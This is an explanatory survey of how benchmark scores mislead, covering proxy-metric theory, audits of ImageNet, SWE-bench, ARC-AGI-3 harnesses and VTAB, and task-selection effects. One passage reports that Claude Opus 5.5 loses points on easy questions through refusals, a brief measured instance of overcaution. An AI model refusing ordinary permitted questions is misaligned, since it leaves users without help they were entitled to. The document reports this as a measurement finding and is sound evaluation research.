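Both C terms depend on how varied the possible models are relative to the number of training examples. C_fine counts small differences between models, and C_coarse counts only large ones. Neither term depends explicitly on the length of the answer, and the first shrinks as N grows. In this sense, coverage generalises faster than cross-entropy. This is because giving an answer less than 1/N of its proper probability lowers a model's training log-likelihood by at least log N. A model that did this on many training examples would have a lower likelihood than a better model, so it could not be the maximum-likelihood solution. KL divergence is hard to control because it depends on the size of each shortfall,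 which this proof does not need to limit.

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, small models learned to find paths through graphs. The KL divergence kept falling during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage predicted pass@N better than KL divergence did when N was large, and about equally well when N was small. When they made the paths longer, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, while coverage did not change.

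A developer cannot calculate the coverage profile directly, because it depends on the unknown distribution that produced the data, so Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between checkpoints. For each pair, the developer counts the held-out examples to which one checkpoint gives at least N times as much probability as the other. The checkpoint with the best worst-case result against its rivals wins. In the example above, model B wins for N = 16, because it gives the right answer at least 16 times as much probability as model A on 10% of prompts, and model A never has such an advantage. For N = 4, model A wins, because it gives the right answer 4.5 times as much probability as model B on 90% of prompts.

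The theorem assumes that one of the possible models matches the data exactly and that training finds the model with the highest likelihood. For one-pass SGD on a simple sequence model, Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can still depend on the length of the answer. Rescaling the gradients removes this dependence, and they suspect that Adam, the basis of the usual optimiser for language models, has a similar benefit. They also assume that the pretraining data contains good answers to the later task. Coverage is necessary for best-of-N in the sense described above, but the minimum requirements for reinforcement learning are still unknown.

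Chen and colleagues' definition of coverage may be too demanding for reasoning problems. It applies to the whole response, so a model that would reach the same answer by different steps can appear to miss it. They suggest measuring coverage of the final answer alone when the reasoning does not matter.

### A linear model of overtraining

Springer and colleagues supported their experiments on overtraining with proofs for a network simple enough to analyse completely. The pretraining task is to learn a linear map from inputs x to outputs y:

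y = A_pre x, with A_pre = U Σ_pre Vᵀ

The matrices U and V contain directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ_pre contains their strengths, σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_d > 0, which Springer and colleagues call features. The network is a product of two weight matrices, W₁W₂, whose entries start very small. Trained with continuous gradient descent on squared error, it learns the features roughly one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning the nth feature lowers the pretraining loss by σ_n², so longer pretraining always improves the base model.

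Now add random noise with variance γ² to every weight. The noise does more damage when the network has learned more features, because each one is another direction in which noise can distort the output. In the idealised model, learning feature n changes the loss after noise by

(2dγ² − σ_n) · σ_n

The loss therefore starts to rise at the first feature weaker than 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, that threshold is 0.5. The table shows the effect of learning five features of decreasing strength.

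| Feature strength | Change in loss before noise | Change in loss after noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | −4.00 | −3.00 |
| 1.0 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| 0.6 | −0.36 | −0.06 |
| 0.4 | −0.16 | +0.04 |
| 0.2 | −0.04 | +0.06 |

The base model improves at every step, but after the third feature, further pretraining makes the noisy model worse. This gives the same U-shaped curve as in the experiments with real language models.

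For fine-tuning, Springer and colleagues assume that the new task has the same directions U and V but different strengths. Two properties of the network matter here. Fine-tuning changes each learned feature independently, and any feature that pretraining has not reached stays at zero. Their main theorem covers fine-tuning without regularisation. It states that there is a constant α₀ such that if

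σ_i^ft > α · σ_i^pre for every i > r, with α > α₀,

then, with high probability, the pretraining loss after fine-tuning rises with every further feature learned from feature r onward. In words, if the new task needs the later features to be much stronger than the old task did, longer pretraining eventually makes the fine-tuned model worse at the old task.

To see why, suppose a single feature has a strength of 0.4 in pretraining and 1.0 in the new task, and fine-tuning runs to completion.

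| What happens to the feature | Error on the pretraining task | Error on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| The network never learns it | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| The network learns it, then fine-tunes freely | 0.36 | 0 |
| The network learns it, then fine-tunes with regularisation (λ = 1) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Without regularisation, fine-tuning raises the feature from 0.4 to 1.0, which is further from the correct pretraining value than zero was. This happens whenever the new strength is more than twice the old one.

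Regularisation adds a penalty equal to λ times the squared distance from the pretrained weights' output map. The feature then stops at (σ_ft + λσ_pre)/(1 + λ), which is 0.7 in the example. The network forgets less but learns less of the new task. Springer and colleagues prove that increasing λ raises the error on the new task and delays the point at which further pretraining starts to do harm.

In the table, learning the feature in pretraining reduces the error on the new task from 1.00 to 0, so longer pretraining helps on that task. The theorem therefore explains how a model can lose more of its old abilities, but not why instruction tuning gave OLMo-1B a lower score on instruction following. Unlike the simplified network, real networks can also learn new features during fine-tuning.

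Liu and colleagues found that longer training improved transfer, whereas in this linear model it does harm. Springer and colleagues see no contradiction, because Liu and colleagues continued training after the loss had converged, and pretraining on web text rarely converges. In the model, the harm comes from learning new features, so it would stop once the network had learned them all.

### Possibility, conditions and frequency

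The lookup table shows that the lowest possible loss does not guarantee the best transfer, and models A and B show that lower loss does not guarantee more success over several attempts. One counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, so both conclusions hold even if such cases are rare in practice.

The theorems also show which measurements would help developers. A developer worried about a heavy tail can test the target performance of the few candidates with the highest proxy scores. One who plans to use reinforcement learning can compare checkpoints at the number of attempts the training will use.

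In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the strong Goodhart's law is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, because the error is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. But the harmful results also require narrow conditions, such as an error with a heavier tail than the target or one whose tail depends on the target. The theorems do not give the probability that a real proxy meets either set of conditions, so estimating how often a failure occurs requires data from real models. Maier and colleagues are also concerned with general-purpose AI systems that developers optimise ever more strongly, a much more extreme case than choosing between a hundred checkpoints.

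The linear model of overtraining has the same limitation. It does not specify after how many tokens further pretraining starts to harm a real language model, so it is consistent with both the decline in the smaller OLMo model and the lack of one in the larger model.

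## Audits of other headline scores

People use benchmark scores to infer more than transfer performance. They may take a score as a sign that a classifier will work on new photographs, that a model's code is good enough to use, or that a chatbot will reliably answer easy questions. An auditor can check such an inference by measuring the property in another way and comparing the results. The headline scores may be wrong in their absolute level, in the gaps between models, or in the order of the models. An error in the level alone does little harm to a developer who only wants the best of several models, but it can mislead one who needs to know whether the best is good enough.

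### New photographs for ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade developing classifiers and testing them on the same 50,000 ImageNet photographs. If the models had become fitted to those photographs, part of the progress on ImageNet would not have been real, and this alone might explain why ImageNet accuracy sometimes fails to predict transfer. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this by building a new test set in the same way as the original. They took 10,000 photographs with similar upload dates from Flickr, the photo-sharing website that ImageNet's creators had used, and paid crowd workers to check the labels under nearly the same instructions.

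Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points. The best model on the original photographs, PNASNet, went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance cannot explain such a drop, because with 10,000 photographs it moves a score by about one point at most. But the order of the models hardly changed. PNASNet fell from first place to third, and AlexNet stayed in 64th. In percentages, the scores closely followed a straight line:

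new accuracy = 1.11 · original accuracy − 20.2

A five-point lead on the old photographs therefore became a lead of about 5.6 points on the new ones. Overfitting should have shrunk the lead, because the later models had benefited from more years of tuning on the old photographs. Recht and colleagues note that they cannot rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same amount.

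"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" suggests that the new photographs were slightly harder than the originals. The researchers recorded what share of workers agreed that each photograph showed its intended class, then built three test sets from the same pool, each with a different selection rule.

| Selection rule | Average agreement | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
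| Match the agreement rates of the original photographs | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Require at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Take the photographs with the highest agreement | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The researchers removed mislabelled photographs from all three sets, yet the choice of rule changed average accuracy by 14 points, about the range of original scores among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet.

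Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how harder photographs can lower every score without changing the order. Let each network have a skill s, and let the difficulty of the photographs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A network's accuracy is then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1 and μ = 0, networks with skills of 1.2 and 1.0 score 80.2% and 76.0%. Raising the average difficulty to 0.5 lowers their scores to 69.0% and 63.8%. Both lose more than ten points, the better network stays ahead, and its lead grows from 4.2 points to 5.2. So the slope above 1 need not mean that better networks cope better with new conditions. Harder photographs can produce it by themselves.

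*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) reports that later work traced the drop to a statistical bias that the replication had accidentally introduced. Noise in the agreement rates, which came from as few as ten workers per photograph, can cause such a bias. A Flickr photograph that nine out of ten workers accept may have scored high by chance, and its true rate is probably lower. Matching the measured rates then yields photographs that are less clear than the originals.

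Under either explanation, the original test set ranked the models correctly and got the gaps between them nearly right, but its absolute accuracy scores were unreliable. A developer could still use it to compare two networks, but had no reason to expect 83% accuracy on new photographs, even from the same website. Because the ranking was correct, the weak links between ImageNet accuracy and transfer need another explanation, at least for models up to 2019.

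### Better labels for the old photographs

A retest that follows the original procedure has the same flaws. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, although many show several objects, and some of its classes are practically duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". A network can therefore name an object correctly and still get no credit.

Beyer and colleagues relabeled the same photographs. They had six networks propose possible labels, about seven per photograph. Where all the networks agreed with the original label, they kept it. For the remaining 24,889 photographs, they asked five people whether each proposed label applied. They discarded 3,163 photographs with no accepted label. A prediction counts as correct on the new measure if it matches any of the photograph's accepted labels.

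Among the weaker half of their networks, each extra point of accuracy on the original ImageNet labels came with 0.86 points on the new labels. Among the stronger half, it came with only 0.51 points, a statistically significant difference in slope. The relationship in the stronger half was still close to linear, so the original labels mostly ranked those networks correctly but exaggerated the gaps between them about twofold.

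This is probably because the newer networks had learned the habits of the people and procedures that produced the labels. Photographs labelled "desktop computer", for example, usually also show a monitor and a keyboard. A network that picked at random among the correct labels would match the ImageNet label about 30% of the time, but Noisy Student, one of the best networks, matched it 71.1% of the time. Learning which of several correct labels ImageNet uses raises the score, but there is no reason it should help with cars or skin lesions. VGG-16, from 2014, already reached 60.0% on the same class, although it did worse than random choice among correct labels on several other ambiguous classes.

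The new labels can only include what at least one network or the original label proposed. In a test on 256 photographs that experts had labelled, the proposals covered 97.1% of the correct labels, so this problem is probably small. Nobody rechecked the photographs on which all the networks agreed with ImageNet, so a shared mistake there would go unnoticed.

The slope of 0.51 can be reconciled with Recht and colleagues' finding that gains on the old test set carried over in full. Their replication used the same one-label rule, so a network that had learned the patterns in ImageNet's labels could also benefit from them on the new photographs. Correcting this error takes little computation, because anyone with a network's predictions can score them again on the new labels without rerunning the network.

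### Faulty tests and leaked answers in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified became the standard test of coding ability for language models after OpenAI released it in August 2024. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and must change the code. It passes if the changed code satisfies tests the model has not seen, which come from the developers' original fix. OpenAI had hired software engineers to choose the 500 problems from 1,699 candidates, and three engineers checked each one.

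OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second, more thorough check. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description did not ask for. One problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a fix for three faults.

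The 59.4% applies to problems chosen because a strong model had trouble with them, so it overstates the rate in the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, which is 16% of the 500 if the other 362 are all sound. The page *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, gives the group's earlier error-rate estimate of 5–10% and now marks the benchmark as "Flawed". If the 82 problems were impossible, the highest achievable score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's statement, so most of the remaining failures could have been due to faulty problems.

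The second defect raises scores. The projects are public, and developers train their models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three reproduced the human fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its ID. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of these, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and the software version that introduced it.

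This is good evidence of leaks but does not show how much they raised scores. OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect real gains in programming ability, which is a stronger claim than its figures support. Still, 31 problems are 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the improvement in the best score over six months. What each leading model saw in training could therefore account for differences of a few points and change their ranking, though it would be much harder to explain a gap of 30 points this way.

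Unlike with ImageNet, rescoring cannot fix this, because nobody can remove the answers from models that have already learned them. OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's problems are broken and withdraws the advice. After AI agents investigated the problems, a researcher made the final judgement and counted 200 broken out of 731. Human engineers counted 249. Both counts cover only the 286 problems that an automatic filter had flagged, so the true number could be higher.

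Some tests in SWE-Bench Pro lower scores by rejecting correct work, while others raise them by checking too little to catch incomplete work. The best score on the public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so models were clearly passing some of the broken problems, but the score alone does not show why.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Even a faultless set of tests checks only whether a change works. A software project's maintainers, who decide which changes go in, also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. To measure the difference on SWE-bench Verified, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's problems. The models were released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know who or what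 had written each change. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted years before.

The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of those human fixes. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. Acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score after this correction, compared with 34.9 points before it.

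METR reports a standard error of 2.7 for the 24.2-point average difference, but this leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% figure. That figure is based on 47 fixes, so its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%. Replacing 68% with the ends of this interval gives an average difference of roughly 16 to 30 points, which is large even at the low end. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good change from a model as one from a person.

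Test results were also a poor measure of some differences between models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 problems and its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 51, but maintainers would have accepted their work at nearly the same rate. Most of the progress consisted of changes that now worked but were badly written. GPT-5 passed on 61 problems, one more than Claude Opus 4, although its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. METR also found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but it calls this weak evidence. Among only the models that led the benchmark when they were released, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

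The models had only one attempt each, whereas a human developer could normally respond to a reviewer's comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and it expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults.

Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around whether a maintainer would accept a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 maintainers wrote for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the maintainer lists the faults that would rule out acceptance, and a solution with any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Some criteria are ordinary tests. Others limit which files a change may touch, or require that the model's own new tests fail on the old code,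 since a test that passes before the fix doesn't check the fix. A language model judges style, and another tool adapts the tests to the names a solution uses, which avoids the `get_annotation` problem.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the full set, 51.8%, but scored only 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. GPT-5.5 came second on those 50 tasks, with 6.3%.

Grading against a fixed list of criteria is consistent, unlike grading by METR's maintainers, but the list reflects one person's judgement. One task requires a function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 regularly used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is identical, but the solution fails because it would break if someone later changed where warnings go. Another maintainer might have accepted it. Cognition also reports 81% fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro, but its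 announcement is inconsistent about whether the figure covers all grading errors or only wrong solutions that pass. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent leaks, which also makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the kind of audit that exposed problems in the older benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates the benchmark "Not enough info".

### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and goal by trial and error, and the score compares the number of actions the player took with the number people needed. A language model needs a harness to play, which is software that passes each screen to the model and sends its moves back to the game. The harness also determines what the model can remember between moves.

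OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much a test harness can affect a score. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

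ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, now tests models in both ways. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort on games that are not fully public.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
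|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

With the adapter, reasoning effort makes almost no difference to how well the model plays these games. Someone who saw only the standard harness results would conclude that extra reasoning is what makes the model good at them.

Developers can choose which of these figures to publicise. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9%, the highest of the twelve results in the table. Choosing the adapter added 37 points, but choosing the best effort level added little, because all six adapter scores are within about three points of one another. FrontierCode also reports each model at its best effort level. Averaging five runs per level keeps the resulting bias small, though a model with more levels has more chances of a lucky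 average.

Mixing setups also distorts comparisons over time. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores by date, has GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. The first score comes from the official harness, but the second must come from the adapter, since GPT-6 Astra's best standard score was 62.7%. On the standard harness, the improvement was about 55 points rather than 92, so more than a third of the apparent gain came from the change of harness. The list also has GPT-6.2 at 100% in November, again without naming the harness.

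Whether the harness changes the order of models is less certain. The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that its settings put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which ARC Prize lists at 30.16%. But the 38.3% comes from the public games, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored higher than on ARC Prize's list even with the official harness. Tripling its listed score would give only about 23%, which is below Claude Opus 5's.

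ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and because a truly general intelligence should manage with it. OpenAI replies that its models are trained to rely on their earlier reasoning and keep it in the company's products, so removing that reasoning tests a condition few users encounter. Both arguments are reasonable. The adapter score is more useful to a business choosing a product, while a researcher comparing models under equal conditions has better reason to use the standard one. Test setup also matters on other benchmarks. When Epoch AI upgraded its software and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose significantly on the same problems.

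### One success and success every time

Most headline scores give the average success rate on a single attempt. For a developer planning reinforcement learning, the chance of at least one success in many attempts can be more useful. Someone automating a routine task needs a model that succeeds on every attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this consistency with 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

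If a model gets c of its n answers to a question right, the chance that k answers drawn from them are all correct is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Kelly and colleagues set k to 4 and multiply the results for the four questions in a family. The product is the chance that all 16 answers, four per question, are right. If 23 of the 24 answers in a family are correct, single-try accuracy is 95.8%, but the family scores only 33%.

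| Model | Single try (%) | All 16 correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 |

The top five of the 18 models average 85.8% on the stricter measure, which requires every answer to be right. The models rank in almost the same order on both measures, with only two pairs of neighbours changing places, but the gaps between them are very different. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 on the stricter measure. Part of the larger gap comes from refusals, which Kelly and colleagues count as failures. Without them, Claude Opus 5.5 would score 67.4%.

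Kelly and colleagues describe the shortfall as a lack of reliability, since nearly every model answers at least one question correctly in nearly every family. That is a lenient standard of ability. A model that always solves three of the four variants in a family and never solves the fourth meets this standard but scores zero on the strict measure, even though it answers each question consistently. On average, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and running the model again and taking the majority answer would not help with those.

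The failure rates do not carry over to everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the rates are higher than they would be on a random sample of easy questions. Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, slightly below the single-try score of every model in the table. They had one attempt and saw only one question per family, so there is no human figure for getting all 16 right.

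Vision questions account for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning helps much less on them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort increased its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. A developer whose task involves pictures would not see this difference in a single average over both kinds of question.

Much of the information in the strict score is already in the ordinary score's error rates. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 2.2% of single attempts wrong and Claude Opus 5.5 gets 8.8% wrong, four times as many. However, the ordinary score does not show how the errors are distributed. If every attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 2.2% chance of failing, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. It actually does so 92.4% of the time because most of its errors fall on a few questions that it nearly always gets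 wrong. A developer can find such questions by testing and route them to a person.

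## How transfer benchmarks are chosen

Designers of transfer benchmarks adapt each model to downstream tasks and test it there, to try to avoid in advance some of the faults that audits find after people have started to rely on a benchmark's scores. The resulting score is still a proxy, because nobody can test a model on every task it will be used for. The score depends on which tasks the designers pick and how they adapt the models, and either choice can prevent or cause a particular kind of misleading score.

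### The rules of VTAB

The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB) is a useful example because Zhai and colleagues first defined the target property and then designed a test for it. Let A be a learning algorithm, such as a pretrained network together with a method for fine-tuning it. Its score is

Score_n(A) = E_{T ~ P} [ accuracy of A(D_T) on task T ]

Here P is a distribution of tasks, T is a task drawn from it, and D_T is a set of n labelled examples of that task. E is the expected value, so the score is the average accuracy that A would reach on randomly drawn tasks after learning from n examples of each.

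Zhai and colleagues describe P informally as the tasks a person can solve from visual input alone. To check that their tasks fit, they showed people 20 examples of each class without explaining the task, then asked them to classify new images. People beat chance on all six tasks tested. They scored 99.0% when counting objects, but only 49.0% when judging distances in a computer-generated maze, where guessing gives 33.3%.

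Nobody can calculate the expected value exactly, so VTAB estimates it by averaging scores on 19 hand-picked tasks. Seven use everyday photographs ("natural"), four use satellite or medical images ("specialised"), and eight require a network to count objects or judge their distance, position or angle, mostly in computer-generated scenes ("structured").

| Rule | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Three kinds of task | A network can do well just because the test images resemble its pretraining photographs |
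| 1,000 labelled examples per task | With plentiful labels, even a poor starting point may end up with a high score |
| No pretraining on the evaluation tasks, even on their unlabelled images | A network can be good at the test without being good at new tasks |
| The same search for fine-tuning settings for every network | A team with more computing power can raise its score by tuning |
| Every task recast as classification | Add-ons built for one task can affect the comparison |

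The limit on labels also keeps tasks from becoming too easy. A network trained from scratch scores 38.5% at counting objects with 1,000 labels and 99.7% with all 70,000. Most of the pretrained networks also exceed 99% with all the labels, so those scores hardly distinguish them.

Zhai and colleagues measured how much the label limit and the tuning budget affect the benefit of pretraining. Their smaller tuning search tries four combinations of settings per task, and their larger one tries 100.

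| Labels per task | Settings tried | From scratch (%) | Pretrained on ImageNet labels (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 42.1 | 65.6 | 23.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 59.2 | 71.2 | 12.0 |
| All | 4 | 75.4 | 89.7 | 14.3 |
| All | 100 | 86.4 | 91.1 | 4.7 |

Pretraining adds 23.5 points in the standard version of VTAB, but a team with plenty of labels and time to tune can expect a much smaller gain. The best pretrained networks ranked similarly under both hyperparameter searches, although the top two changed places.

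### What the three groups revealed

Averaging the published task scores by group shows more detail than the total. The middle row is for a self-supervised network that learned to recognise how far a photograph had been rotated.

| Pretraining | Natural (%) | Specialised (%) | Structured (%) | All 19 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 72.6 | 82.2 | 51.1 | 65.6 |
| Rotation | 53.3 | 78.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
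| None | 26.9 | 65.8 | 43.6 | 42.1 |

Pretraining on ImageNet labels adds 45.7 points on natural tasks but only 7.5 on structured ones. Most of the smaller gain comes from one task, estimating the distance to the nearest vehicle in street scenes. The average gain on the other seven structured tasks is 3.1 points, and on three of them the network trained from scratch did better. Zhai and colleagues suggest that training a network to name objects makes it discard information that these tasks require. For example, a network doesn't need to encode a dog's position to label the dog correctly.

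Networks from image generators did worst as a group. Four autoencoders, which learn to compress images and rebuild them, scored between 31.9% and 37.5%, below training from scratch. BigGAN produced some of the most realistic images of its time, but its discriminator, which learned to tell real images from generated ones, scored 44.0% in one version and 35.3% in another. BigBiGAN, which also trains an encoder, was the exception and reached 59.1%.

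The 35.3% probably understates the quality of that network's features. It scored no better than guessing on three tasks, which suggests that fine-tuning failed. With frozen features, it averaged 43.3%. Giving every network the same few settings equalises the effort, but those settings may suit some networks badly.

Testing only with frozen features would also have made unlabelled images look like a worse substitute for labels than they are. After fine-tuning, two networks trained on a self-supervised task and only a tenth of the ImageNet labels came within 1 to 2 points of the fully supervised network. With a linear classifier on frozen features, they were 4 to 5 points behind.

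### Where the images come from

Varied tasks can still draw their images from a narrow range of sources. Fang and colleagues found that all 12 datasets in the 2018 comparison by Kornblith and colleagues came from the web, often through keyword searches on Flickr or Google. They also note that nearly all of VTAB's images came from the web or from computer simulations. ImageNet's images came from the web too, so these tests may favour networks pretrained on ImageNet.

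Fang and colleagues wanted their own datasets to come from varied sources, so they looked for scientific, commercial and medical images that had not been collected from the web for a benchmark. They also wanted tasks that specialists had designed for a real application. A set of real satellite images would not meet this criterion if, to save money, someone had labelled only one type of building when the application needed labels for every type.

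Fang and colleagues also wanted well-tuned results to compare with, so that they could distinguish a failure to transfer from a limit on the score a task allows. If networks level off well below a score someone else has achieved on the same task, such a limit can't explain the plateau. So they took four of their six datasets from popular Kaggle competitions, where many teams had competed for the best score.

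A drawback of this criterion is that it limits the choice to problems that have attracted many competitors. Accuracy on EuroSAT, one of the two datasets from outside Kaggle, was already close to its ceiling. VTAB also uses EuroSAT, but it trains on 1,000 labeled images, which leaves more room for networks to differ. Training from scratch gives 84.8%, and the best pretrained network reaches 95.9%.

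Fang and colleagues conjecture that a large enough model trained on enough web data could do well on most or all benchmarks taken from the web without doing well on others. Their results with CLIP, which learned from captioned web images, only partly support this. With the architecture held fixed, CLIP's pretraining data improved results on three of the six practical datasets, including the microscope images of proteins, so web data can evidently help with some images unlike those on the web.

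### Changing the tasks changes the winner

The network pretrained on labels beats the rotation network by 6.0 points on VTAB. Leaving out the seven natural tasks changes that:

labels: (4 · 82.15 + 8 · 51.13) / 12 = 61.5%

rotation: (4 · 78.58 + 8 · 55.54) / 12 = 63.2%

The rotation network wins on nine of the 19 tasks: all eight structured tasks and one natural task, reading house numbers. The other network is the better choice for a photo library, but someone building a robot may prefer the rotation network. If the natural and specialised groups get equal weight, the two networks tie when the structured group has 72% of the total weight. In VTAB's plain average, the structured group has 42%.

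Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, studied how the choice of tasks changes the ranking of 32 models on VTAB. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau (τ), where (1 + τ)/2 is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order. The ranking on structured tasks had a τ of about 0.7 with the full ranking, so they agreed on about 85% of pairs. Single tasks had an average τ of about 0.60 with the full ranking, and some correlated negatively with it. A different model came first in each of the three task groups, and 12 different models came first on at least one of the 19 tasks.

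These figures are biased in opposite directions. The structured tasks are part of the full score, which raises their correlation with it. Counting winners exaggerates the disagreement when several leading models are nearly tied, because luck can then decide which model ranks first on each task.

Language benchmarks show the same pattern. Dehghani and colleagues compared 55 models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks from SuperGLUE's eight language-understanding tasks, and found six different winners. Yet some weak architectures never reached the top five in the selections the paper lists. A benchmark can therefore filter out poor candidates even if it doesn't reliably identify the best one. The same distinction appears in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), which ranks 13 language models by how often they give unsafe answers. The rankings changed most for models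 in the middle, one of which moved across nine positions depending on the benchmark and scoring method.

Zhai and colleagues had reported much more stable rankings. When they gave equal weight to each of VTAB's groups, the new ranking had a τ of 0.97 with the original. They also found several sets of five tasks that reproduced the full ranking almost perfectly, but they searched every possible set of five to find them. Their models ranged from worse than no pretraining to excellent, and they warn that small sets may be less reliable for comparing similar models.

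The model with the best overall score may not be the best at many individual tasks. *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (2025) describes a contest to fine-tune language models with limited computing power, in which the winning model came first in only one of eight test scenarios. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) changed the mixture of school and professional subjects in a language benchmark and compared each model's ranks under different mixtures. In English, the ranks differed significantly in 53.3% of those comparisons.

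Developers can also choose the weights systematically. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) describes a method that learns weights for existing benchmark questions from pairs of models whose correct order is already known. Its main experiment takes the correct order from scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The experiment excludes IFEval from the reweighted questions because the method could otherwise have recovered that order by giving most of the weight to IFEval's own questions.

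### How uncertain an average is

A fixed set of tasks still leaves some uncertainty about which model is better. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated this uncertainty for 16 networks on the VTAB leaderboard. They used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average. They did not have the networks' answers to individual images, so they simulated answers that matched the published accuracies.

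The top two networks were both trained on ImageNet labels together with a self-supervised task. One led the other by 0.3 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.8, so the data could not show which was better. Both clearly beat the network trained on labels alone, by 1.6 and 1.3 points. The simulation did not account for real networks' tendency to fail on the same images, so the true intervals for these differences are probably narrower.

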